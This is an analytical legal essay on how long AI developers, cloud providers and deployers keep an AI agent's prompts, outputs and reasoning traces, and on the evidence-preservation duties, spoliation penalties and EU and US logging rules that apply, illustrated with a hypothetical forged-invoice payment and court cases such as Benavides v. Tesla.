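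Using a model through a cloud company can change who holds the record. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* warns customers that OpenAI's approval of zero retention on its own API does not apply to OpenAI models on Google Cloud. By default, Google logs prompts and responses for OpenAI's flagship models for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's most capable models, the retained data stays with the cloud company, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. But Google requires customers of Claude Fable 5 to agree to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires a similar sharing setting for certain models. A lawyer looking for the record of the 1 March run might have to write to both the cloud company and the model's developer to find out which has it.

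### How long the developers keep their copies

The consumer terms below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Anthropic's API terms come from *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and Google's come from *Abuse monitoring*.

| Data | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years in de-identified form if the user allows training | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
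| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business accounts | 72 hours |
| Ordinary API requests | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days |
| Content that safety systems flag | Longer than 30 days if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Up to two years, and the safety scores up to seven | Up to 90 days on Google Cloud |

Under Google's API terms, a copy of the run would last until 25 April, the day the supplier complains if no clerk has noticed the error first. Anthropic's terms are harder to apply. Anthropic promises on its privacy page to delete API data within 30 days, but states in its technical documentation that it does not retain most conversation content by default. Both statements can be true, since immediate deletion also meets the 30-day limit, but a distributor that reads them on 10 March cannot tell whether Anthropic still has the run.

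The longer retention periods for flagged content may not help the supplier. Developers mainly use classifiers to detect customers who misuse a model, for instance to write malware. An accounts department paying an invoice looks innocent, even when the invoice is forged, so the developer would probably keep records of the run only for the ordinary period.

When business customers can retrieve transcripts through Anthropic's Compliance API, Anthropic keeps those from apps that run on employees' own machines, such as Claude Code, for six years by default. Customers on its Enterprise plan can choose how long their chats are kept, with a minimum of 30 days. A customer that sets this period can hardly deny that it controls the records, and OpenAI told the New York court that its enterprise customers control retention.

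### Zero data retention in 2026

Under a rule in force since June 2026, Anthropic retains data from its most capable models for 30 days and generally does not offer zero data retention for them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the corresponding versions of Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use. After business customers objected, Anthropic offered eligible ones a temporary exception for the Fable models, limited mainly to their own internal applications. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates this change, because 30 days is still the default.

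OpenAI still offers zero retention for its frontier models, but it may withdraw it from particular customers for particular models after written notice. It may then keep those customers' content in encrypted logs, which employees review only if the law requires it. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep flagged content and have staff read it.

Both companies are also moving the stored data to their customers. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it is introducing in phases from autumn 2026, can save monitoring data to cloud storage that the customer controls. Customers who combine OpenAI's zero retention with its Private Safety Processing must set up their own storage. For its Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) model, Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's environment. Google considers this compatible with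 zero retention for customers with a negotiated cloud agreement, because none of its staff review the logs.

These arrangements protect privacy, but they also help whoever later wants the evidence. If the distributor's own cloud account contains the prompts and outputs of 1 March, the distributor possesses them, so nobody has to argue about whether it has the practical ability to obtain them. A legal hold issued on 10 March would cover them immediately. A distributor that chose zero retention to avoid keeping records may therefore still have them.

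### Reasoning that its owner cannot read

Moving the logs does not give the distributor its agent's raw reasoning. McCanna, who writes a personal blog, searched the session files Claude Code saved on his machine and found a 600-character encrypted signature where he expected the model's reasoning. He says this is worth knowing before promising anyone an audit trail.

Under zero retention, the developer has the key but stores no reasoning, so the distributor's encrypted copy may be the only one left. Under the legal-right test, the distributor controls the encrypted file but probably not the text. McCanna says full reasoning is available under an enterprise agreement, although Anthropic's documentation describes the visible text as always a summary. A customer that negotiated a right to the full reasoning would also control the readable text.

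The supplier could ask the court to order the distributor to return the file to the developer for decryption. The developer would probably object that raw reasoning is a trade secret. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason when it first hid reasoning traces in 2024. Under Rule 45, which governs subpoenas, a judge may refuse or limit a demand for trade secrets. A judge could also let a single expert read the text under a confidentiality order, as courts often do for source code. No court appears to have ruled on such a request.

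The distributor should preserve more than the encrypted field. For some accounts, Anthropic rejects a request that returns encrypted reasoning if anyone has altered the instructions, tools or messages that came before it. Continuing the run from that point may therefore require the whole conversation exactly as it was. Developers also sometimes change their encryption keys, and an old file could become unreadable if the developer does not keep the old key.

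### Reaching a company outside the lawsuit

A contract clause is the most reliable way to secure records that another company holds. The distributor could negotiate a right to export its logs and to have the developer suspend deletion on request. Spencer Fane's *Prompts and Production* (2026) warns that a company may lose relevant data within its control if it expects a lawsuit but leaves a tool's deletion defaults unchanged. The clause would let the distributor prevent that loss, but it would also give the distributor a legal right to the data and so make it answerable for them in every federal court. The distributor's lawyers may therefore advise against asking for the clause.

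Without a clause, the distributor or the supplier can send the developer a preservation letter. However, a company outside a dispute generally has no duty to preserve evidence for it, and a letter that only asks it to do so does not usually create one. Rule 37(e) also applies only where "a party" failed to take reasonable steps to preserve information. If the distributor writes that the model was defective and that it may sue the developer, the developer can foresee a lawsuit against itself and has its own duty to preserve evidence from then on.

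The distributor can also tell the supplier which companies have records. The Sedona Conference recommends that a party that does this within a reasonable time should not face sanctions if the company holding the data later loses it, except in extraordinary circumstances. This protects the distributor better than the evidence, because the developer may have deleted a 30-day log before the supplier hears of it.

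A Rule 45 subpoena lets a party demand data from a company outside the case, subject to the same limit of possession, custody or control. It is binding, but it comes late because it requires a pending lawsuit and the parties must normally meet to plan discovery first. If the supplier sues on 1 June, even a quick subpoena would not come until July, when the developer's ordinary copies of the run would already be gone under all three companies' API terms. The recipient then has up to 14 days to object, and the court must protect it from significant expense.

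The Stored Communications Act of 1986 may be another obstacle. It forbids certain communication and computing providers to disclose the contents of customers' communications, and courts have generally found no exception for civil subpoenas. It is unsettled whether the Act covers a company that serves a language model. The distributor could probably avoid the problem by consenting to disclosure, so the supplier may do better to seek an order against the distributor than against the developer.

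The government has a faster method. Under section 2703(f) of Title 18, part of the same statute, a provider that receives a request from a government body must preserve "records and other evidence in its possession" for 90 days while the government seeks a court order or other legal process. The government can send the request without a judge's approval and renew it for another 90 days. If the distributor reports the fraud and an FBI agent writes to the developer on 12 March, the developer must keep its copy of the run until 10 June, or until 8 September with a renewal. Logs kept for 30 days would still contain the run, so the request could save evidence that a civil subpoena would come too late to obtain.

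The request covers only records that already exist when the provider receives it. In its manual on electronic evidence, the Justice Department tells prosecutors not to use these letters for records not yet created. The FBI's letter would therefore not cover the agent's runs on 13 March, and under zero retention the provider would have nothing from 1 March to preserve. Private litigants cannot send these letters, and here too it is uncertain which AI developers the statute covers.

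The duty to preserve therefore falls on the distributor. It extends to some of what other companies hold for the distributor, and to more of it in New York than in California. Each of the other companies, even if it holds the record, must preserve it only if it can foresee a claim against itself, or once it receives a subpoena or a government request.

### Running the model in-house

The distributor could avoid much of this by running an open-weight model, whose published parameters anyone can download, on its own machines. The prompts, outputs and model settings would then be in its possession, and no developer's 30-day limit would apply. It could also save the raw reasoning, which is visible to whoever runs such a model. In *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user notes that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model offers full access to its reasoning,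 unlike the company's hosted models.

A legal hold on 10 March could then cover the trace, the exact model and everything needed to rerun it. If the trace was missing, the distributor could not blame a vendor. The bank and the operator of the second agent would still hold their own records, so the reason for the reassuring reply would be just as hard to obtain.

Hosting the model in-house also removes an outside check on the distributor's record. When a developer hosts the model, the developer's logs can show, for as long as they last, whether that record is complete. If the distributor hosts the model and a manager edits the log before anyone sues, there is no second copy of the agent's reasoning to compare with the edited log.

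## Penalties for lost records and the incentive to keep fewer

The distributor carries most of the duty to preserve its agent's records, so the penalties it would face for losing them matter a good deal. The monitoring argument's fifth premise is that penalties for lost evidence push companies towards more logging by default. The committee that rewrote Rule 37(e) in 2015 was trying to have the opposite effect. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about how to treat lost data, and some let a judge tell the jury that it could assume evidence lost through negligence was unfavourable to the party that lost it. Fear of this led companies to spend "excessive effort and money on preservation", according to the committee's notes, which e-Discovery Team's *Rule 37(e)* reprints. The new rule reserves the most severe penalties for deliberate loss.

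### Six questions about a deleted trace

A federal judge who applies the rule has to answer up to six questions.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the party have a duty to preserve the data? | Next question | No penalty |
| Is the data lost? | Next question | Rule 37(e) does not apply |
| Did the party fail to take reasonable steps to keep it? | Next question | No penalty |
| Can more discovery restore or replace it? | No further measures | Next question |
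| Did the loss prejudice the other side, meaning harm its ability to make its case? | Measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice" | None of these measures |
| Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the data? | The judge may presume the data was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or end the case against that party | None of these penalties |

A judge who finds that a party destroyed evidence to keep it from an opponent does not also have to find prejudice, because that party presumably thought the evidence would help the opponent.

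Suppose the distributor's software is set to delete the readable summary of the purchasing agent's reasoning after 30 days. The clerk finds the error on 10 March, and a lawyer orders a hold on email but forgets the agent's logs. The software deletes the summary on 31 March.

The distributor had a duty to preserve the summary from 10 March. Whether it took reasonable steps is less certain, because Subject to Inquiry notes that courts do not yet appear to have settled which steps are reasonable for AI records. The committee wanted judges to consider a party's resources and experience of litigation, and said the rule "does not call for perfection". But the distributor only had to change one setting, at almost no cost, and its lawyers would struggle to defend its failure to do so.

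The judge would then look for a replacement for the lost summary. The distributor may still have the encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which could serve as a replacement if the developer can be made to decrypt it. Running the agent again on the forged email would not replace the summary.

Prejudice depends on what the lawsuit is about. In cases over forged payment instructions, American courts have often asked which side could more easily have prevented the fraud. If the lost summary showed that the agent noticed the new account number and paid anyway, it would be strong evidence for the supplier. Because nobody can read a lost record, the rule lets judges decide which side must prove prejudice. The judge might let the supplier tell the jury that the summary was lost, or stop the distributor from claiming that its agent had checked the account carefully. The committee warned against using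 these milder measures to decide the whole case.

The severe penalties require what Allman (2024) calls "specific intent", and forgetting to preserve a log does not meet that requirement. The committee reasoned that carelessly lost data might have favoured either side, so its loss is not evidence of what it contained. If a manager had read the summary on 12 March and decided to let the 30 days run out, the distributor could lose the case because of the same automatic deletion.

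Rule 37(e) applies only in federal courts. In New York's state courts, a judge can let the jury draw an adverse inference from a negligent loss of evidence, as the state's highest court confirmed in *Pegasus Aviation v. Varig* (2015). Some states also allow a separate lawsuit over spoliation, which the federal rule does not affect. The distributor could therefore face a heavier penalty for the forgotten setting if the supplier sued in a state court.

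### A debugging log and a chat setting

The decided case closest to a lost agent log is *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal* (2022), in northern California. Meta accused BrandTotal of taking data from its social networks without permission, including access tokens, the codes that keep a user logged in. BrandTotal's software sent some of those tokens to a debugging log, which recorded what the software did and deleted each entry after 30 days. According to Sidley, some of BrandTotal's developers knew this when Meta sued in October 2020, but the company let the deletions continue for about a year.

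Magistrate Judge Joseph Spero had "little trouble concluding" that BrandTotal should have kept the log. He also found that the loss made it harder for Meta to prove how much data BrandTotal had taken. But he thought it plausible that the company had overlooked a troubleshooting tool while preserving more obvious records, so Meta had not proved intent. He ordered BrandTotal to pay 75% of what Meta had spent on the sanctions motion.

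Spero also decided that the jury should hear about the lost log, and that jurors could infer the log was unfavourable to BrandTotal if they found that BrandTotal had lost it intentionally. He relied on the court's inherent authority, which is odd, because the committee wrote in its notes that Rule 37(e) "forecloses reliance on inherent authority". The result is easier to defend than his reasoning, since the notes allow a judge to leave the question of intent to the jury.

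Changing a retention setting after a dispute begins is much riskier than overlooking one. In *Drips Holdings v. Teledrip* (2022), a trademark case in Ohio, the defendant expected a lawsuit when it cut the retention period for its Slack messages from indefinite to seven days. It said it was protecting customers' confidential information under California's privacy law and an international standard. According to the law firm Troutman, the court found that neither required the deletion and ordered that the jury be told it must presume the lost messages were unfavourable to the defendant.

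A company can also make an oversight worse by hiding it. AllRide, a self-driving startup accused of stealing trade secrets, discovered in mid-June 2019 that its email system was still deleting messages. It did not tell the court or its opponent, WeRide, until two months later, the night before a hearing. According to Orrick's *Spoliation by Self-Driving Startup Leads to Terminating Sanctions* (2020), Judge Edward Davila called the loss "staggering" and held that lesser sanctions would be futile, so AllRide lost the case by default.

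The lesson for the distributor from these cases is to stop the deletion and admit the mistake as soon as anyone notices it. None of the three judges penalised a company for choosing a short retention period before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit.

### The crash data that Tesla said it did not have

The best-known recent dispute over missing machine records is *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked car and then a young couple, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

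Within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a package of data from its cameras and driving software. Tesla's server confirmed that it had arrived, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. When the plaintiffs asked for the data in 2023, Tesla said it had searched its servers and found no snapshot.

In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computer from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker known as greentheonly examined a copy of the computer's contents. Within minutes he found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then admitted that the data had been on its servers all along.

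In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom refused the plaintiffs' requests to enter judgment against Tesla or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), she called Tesla's failure to find the data negligent but did not find enough evidence that it was deliberate. Three months before trial, the plaintiffs also had everything they had asked for. She ordered Tesla to pay their fees and costs for recovering and analysing the data. She did not apply Rule 37(e), because the data had survived.

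In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. It awarded more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company (Marquette Law School, 2025), a total usually rounded to $243 million. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (*Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, 2026).

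Nobody knows how much of the award was a reaction to the missing data. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that three witnesses had testified only about that data. According to Tesla, Bloom ruled that the company's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but still let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla also quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who had told the press that the jury understood the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up. Tesla has a reason to attribute the award to this evidence, because improper evidence is a ground for a new trial. Two other experts in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) pointed instead to weak driver monitoring and to Tesla's failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads.

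If the data dispute influenced the jury, it cost Tesla far more than the judge's order did. A company deciding how carefully to preserve its logs has to consider that possibility, although no rule sets how much it would cost.

Both sides used the recovered data at trial. A video made from it shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer called the data "amazingly helpful" because he thought it showed that an attentive driver could have reacted. The plaintiffs' lawyer used it to argue that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

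The plaintiffs could prove that Tesla had the data only because the police had kept a second copy for five years. The distributor's agent runs on other companies' servers, so it leaves no computer at the scene for the police to collect.

A Florida state judge took a harsher view of Tesla in a separate case, which also concerned records the company had withheld rather than lost. In October 2025 he found that Tesla had acted "willfully or with contumacious and deliberate disregard" of two 2023 orders. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Tesla did not hand over 123,000 pages of testing records until July 2025.

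### Europe's presumption of a defect

The EU's new Product Liability Directive uses a different penalty. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of private data. The distributor is a company and its loss is purely financial, so it could not use the directive to recover $180,000.

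Suppose instead that a family asks a household agent to tidy its online storage. The agent deletes ten years of photographs, and the family pays a specialist to recover them. If the family sues the agent's manufacturer and presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose its relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the agent was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

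The family does not have to prove that the manufacturer meant to hide anything. Under a rule like this, Tesla's negligent failure to produce the snapshot might have been enough for a court to presume that Autopilot was defective, which is close to what Bloom refused to order.

The directive mostly does not penalise a manufacturer for never having logged. The duty to disclose covers evidence at the defendant's disposal. It can require the manufacturer to compile a new document from existing data, which goes further than the ReplayTV ruling, but the manufacturer cannot compile a log from data that no longer exists. One important exception is that courts must also presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. According to the directive's preamble, this includes a product that lacks a logging function required by law.

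A missing log could also help the family indirectly. The court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the family shows that it is likely.

The directive could encourage or discourage voluntary logging. A manufacturer with good logs can rebut a presumption more easily. But claimants in much of continental Europe have had few ways to obtain a company's internal records. The directive gives them one, so any log a manufacturer keeps is now more likely to reach an opponent.

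### When keeping a record pays

A simple model shows how these penalties affect a company's choice. Let q be the chance of a lawsuit in which the record matters, V the record's value to the company's defence, and H the harm it would do in court. Let s be the chance that a court punishes its loss, L the size of that penalty, and C the cost of storing the record and protecting the privacy of the people in it. Keeping the record pays if

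q(V + sL) > C + qH

In this invented example, V = $100,000, L = $400,000, C = $1,000 and H = $250,000. The figures suit a reasoning trace that is more likely to embarrass its owner than to help them.

| Situation | q | s | Benefit of keeping | Cost of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone foresees a dispute | 0.02 | 0 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| After the duty begins, if the record exists | 0.5 | 0.5 | $150,000 | $126,000 |
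| After the duty begins, if the software never made the record | 0.5 | 0 | $50,000 | $126,000 |

Before a dispute there is no duty to preserve the record, so s is zero. The penalty L then drops out of the calculation, and raising it has no effect. Keeping the record is worthwhile only if q(V − H) is greater than C, which is impossible when the record is expected to do more harm than good, however likely a lawsuit is.

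Once the duty begins, the penalty makes keeping the record worthwhile only if s is above 0.38. A company that does this calculation and then deletes the record is acting with intent, so it risks the severe penalties if anyone finds out. In the third row, the company is $76,000 better off because its software never made the record. Unless a judge orders logging, as in *Bunnell*, the company can't be punished for losing a record that never existed.

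The fifth premise could still be partly right, because companies make mistakes. The New York Times lost its ChatExplorer logs despite a legal hold, and a company that expects to be slow might keep records longer for safety. Suppose a hold has a one in four chance of failing, and a court then has a one in two chance of punishing the loss. That makes s = 0.125 even before a dispute, and raises the benefit of keeping the record from $2,000 to $3,000, which is still less than the $6,000 cost. The real effect would probably be smaller, because courts tend to punish honest mistakes with legal fees far below $400,000.

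The model also leaves out every use of a record outside court. If the trace saves the distributor's engineers more than $4,000 worth of debugging, the distributor should keep it even before a dispute. An action log is even more worth keeping, because it often shows that the agent stayed within its spending limit and asked for approval. With V = $200,000 and H = $100,000, keeping the log pays whenever the chance of a lawsuit is above 1%.

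Developers' behavior is consistent with this. OpenAI resumed its normal deletions once the court allowed it, and Anthropic's longer retention is meant to detect misuse. The pending sanctions motion against OpenAI could lead to harsher penalties for losing records during a lawsuit, but it would not give companies that aren't in a dispute a reason to start keeping them.

### Long action logs and short reasoning logs

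Advice to companies follows much the same logic. *Your Agent Transcripts Are Discoverable, and Legal Never Signed Off*, a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, recommends storing an agent's actions separately from its reasoning. It suggests keeping action logs for 12 months or more, prompts and final answers for 90 days to a year, and raw reasoning for the shortest time the company can tolerate. The post presents these periods as established practice without identifying who follows them, so they are one engineer's rule of thumb.

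The blog's argument about reasoning is persuasive, though. In its example, a customer service agent suspects a customer of exploiting the refund policy, considers refusing the refund, and then refers the case to a human. An engineer would see a working safeguard, but an opposing lawyer could read the jury only the part where the agent accuses the customer. The action log is less quotable, and the company can use it to prove that it took reasonable care.

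Short retention periods are legal if a company applies them consistently and suspends deletion when a dispute arises. The US Supreme Court said in *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005) that managers may ordinarily tell employees to follow a valid retention policy, even one designed partly to keep information from the government. K&L Gates advises that exploratory prompts and drafts that do not inform business decisions may not be worth keeping. That advice would not clearly cover the purchasing agent's reasoning, which led directly to a payment. Troutman adds that a company that deletes too much may lose evidence it needs for its own defence.

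Privacy law gives companies another reason to delete records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to collect only the personal data they need (data minimisation) and to keep data that identifies people only for as long as their purpose requires (storage limitation). The purchasing agent's records would contain the clerk's name, and probably the names and messages of people at the supplier. The most serious violations of the GDPR can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Troutman lists 16 US states that also have minimisation rules.

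These rules still let a company keep records to detect fraud or secure its systems if it sets a retention period it can justify. France's data protection authority generally recommends six months to a year for security logs. The GDPR also lets a company refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim. But the mere possibility of a future lawsuit is a weak reason to keep records of every run indefinitely. European privacy law therefore reinforces the pattern in the model, in which a company deletes records until a particular dispute gives it a reason to stop.

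The engineering blog also advises companies to save the full reasoning only for runs that produce an error and for a small random sample of the rest. The run of 1 March produced no error, so software set up this way would most likely have saved none of that run's reasoning.

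## Laws that require AI systems to keep logs

For most agents, no law requires engineers to save the full reasoning every time, so they can choose to save it only after an error. A record-keeping law removes that choice by requiring records whether or not anyone foresees a dispute. Unlike the duty to preserve, such a law could already have applied when the distributor's agent read the forged email on 1 March. The EU, the United States and China all have record-keeping laws, but most apply only to particular industries or uses, and few would cover an agent that pays invoices.

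### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act comes closest to a general logging law for AI. Its logging duties apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The Act divides these duties between the deployer and the "provider", the company that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name. A software firm that builds purchasing agents on OpenAI's model and sells them under its own brand is the provider of those agents.

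According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Every provider of such a system must therefore build logging software in advance, even if no lawsuit is expected. In 2002, by contrast, Judge Cooper refused to make the manufacturer of ReplayTV write logging software for its opponents' benefit.

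The article is much vaguer about what the log must contain. It requires logging of events relevant to three purposes: recognising when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result.

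An agent does most of its damage through tool calls, so a log that omits them could hardly serve any of the three purposes. The case for logging reasoning traces is weaker, because Article 12 does not mention them and a provider that gets only a summary from the model's developer cannot log the original. A technical standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, may eventually fill in the details. ComplexDiscovery reports that the standard's final draft went to a ballot on 28 August 2026.

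activeMind.legal's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26* give the retention duties of providers and deployers respectively. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If this rule had covered the distributor, the log of 1 March would have lasted until 1 September. A supplier complaining on 25 April would have had 129 days to secure it.

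Each company has to keep only the logs "under their control", and neither article defines control. Logs on the distributor's servers plainly qualify. A developer that stores nothing under zero data retention has no logs to keep, so the deployer's copy would matter even more in Europe than in the United States.

Article 26 also requires a deployer to assign competent people to oversee the system and to monitor how it operates, which no preservation rule does. If the deployer has reason to think that normal use may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

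The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires providers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how their systems perform, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. This analysis ought to cover interactions like the second agent's reassuring reply about the forged email. But neither article sets a deadline for reviewing logs or a number of runs to review. A provider that reviewed error rates every three months might well comply with Article 72, but it would never have seen the payment of 1 March.

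The deadlines are much firmer after a serious incident. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report the incident within 15 days of learning about it. The limit falls to ten days if somebody has died, and to two days for a widespread infringement of the law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's definition of a serious incident also covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A company's loss of $180,000 to a forger probably would not count.

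Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This small preservation duty addresses a weakness of evidence law, which does little to stop a developer from changing a model before anyone foresees a lawsuit. Read literally, though, the duty applies only to investigations that involve altering the system, so it would not cover a model update scheduled months earlier. The article also does not mention logs.

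### When the duties begin, and for which agents

None of the logging duties is in force yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provisions | High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |
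|---|---|---|
| Articles 12, 19 and 26 (logging, retention, monitoring by deployers) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Articles 72 and 73 (monitoring by providers, incident reports) | Formally since 2 August 2026 | Formally since 2 August 2026 |

Articles 72 and 73, in the second row, have little to apply to until December 2027. They bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that define such systems.

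Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole product type, so a provider that lawfully sold one copy before that date can keep selling identical copies without a logging function. Whether an agent stays exempt depends largely on whether replacing its underlying model counts as a significant design change. The Omnibus does not specify this, but it probably should count, because providers replace models often and a new model can behave very differently.

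The Omnibus added one power that resembles a preservation order. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as an agent that OpenAI builds and sells on its own model. It can order the companies it supervises to retain all the data it considers necessary to assess whether they comply with the Act, even if nobody is suing them. Like Judge Wang's order to OpenAI, such an order could suspend ordinary deletion, but a regulator would choose the data for the purpose of assessing compliance. The order must help enforce a duty under the Act, and few of those duties currently concern an agent's behaviour.

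An ordinary business agent has to keep logs only if it is high-risk. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent counts as an AI system, usually with a general-purpose model inside it, rather than as a separate legal category. The high-risk rules apply only if the agent's use puts it in that class. *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen likewise described agents as "mainly" having elements of general-purpose AI systems.

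Paying invoices for industrial parts is not on the list of high-risk uses. If the distributor operated in Germany and its agent's instructions limited it to purchasing, Article 12 would almost certainly not apply to the agent.

A general office agent that the distributor bought ready-made could count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Terms of service that forbid screening job applicants would not be enough to avoid this classification if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs.

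On that reading, the distributor would be deploying a high-risk system and would have to keep its logs for six months, even if it used the agent only to pay for bolts. This surprising result may not hold, because the guidelines are a consultation draft, the final version will not be binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers could also avoid this result by marketing a "purchasing agent" and a "recruitment agent" separately. A distributor that then used its purchasing agent to screen applicants would itself become a provider, with a provider's duties.

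A few developers must report serious incidents whatever the agent does. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, to notify the AI Office of such incidents. This duty is already in force and could cover a catastrophic failure of someone else's agent that runs on the model. It does not require the developer to log every run.

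### American rules for particular industries

No federal statute requires AI systems in general to keep logs. American law sets separate record-keeping rules for each industry, and the strictest apply to broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers or for themselves.

Rule 17a-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a broker-dealer to create a memorandum of every customer order. The memorandum must show the order's terms, the account, the price, and the times the firm received and entered the order. It must also identify whoever entered or accepted the order for the customer, or note that the customer entered it electronically. Rule 17a-4 requires the firm to keep these memoranda and its business communications, including internal ones, for three years, and its main ledgers for six.

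If an AI agent at a brokerage firm buys shares for a customer, the firm must keep a record of the order, whatever software made the trade. The rule on communications would cover the agent's emails to the customer. Messages between two of the firm's agents seem to count as internal communications, though the SEC wrote the rule for people. A reasoning trace is less clearly a communication, because the model doesn't send it to anyone.

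FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokerage firms, warns in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and that multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions, and describes storing prompts and outputs as a useful practice for generative AI. These suggestions do not add to the records that the SEC's rules require firms to keep.

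The SEC enforces those rules even when no lawsuit depends on the missing records. In December 2021 it fined JPMorgan's brokerage arm $125 million because employees had discussed business on personal phones and the firm had not kept the messages. Similar penalties against other firms later totaled more than $2 billion. Evidence law has no comparable enforcement. In the earlier example of an embarrassing reasoning trace, keeping the trace before any dispute cost $6,000 and brought a benefit of $2,000. A 2% chance of a $250,000 fine for not having it adds $5,000 to the benefit, which makes keeping the trace worthwhile.

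Lenders must keep records and explain their decisions, and the duty to explain may matter more. Regulation B, which implements the federal ban on discrimination in lending, requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the specific reasons, or how to obtain them. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew a circular that applied this requirement to complex AI models. The requirement is in the regulation itself and still stands, according to *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026).

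Guda and colleagues, who are practitioners, used several cooperating agents to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents cleared about four in five cases on the same day, whereas manual checks had taken several days. An internal audit then found that nobody could match the logs of tool calls to their cases. All the agent frameworks the team used needed extra work to produce a record of each decision that would support a refusal notice. The team therefore recorded the messages between agents so that it could trace each factor in a decision to its source.

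This is one deployment, described by the people who built it, but it shows that a rule can push a company towards better agent logs even if the rule doesn't mention agents. A lender cannot truthfully report why its agents refused an applicant unless it has recorded what they relied on.

Regulation B also requires lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months, along with any other "written or recorded information used in evaluating the application". That could include a reasoning trace, though a lender might argue that the trace is the evaluation itself rather than information used in it. Regulators have not settled the question.

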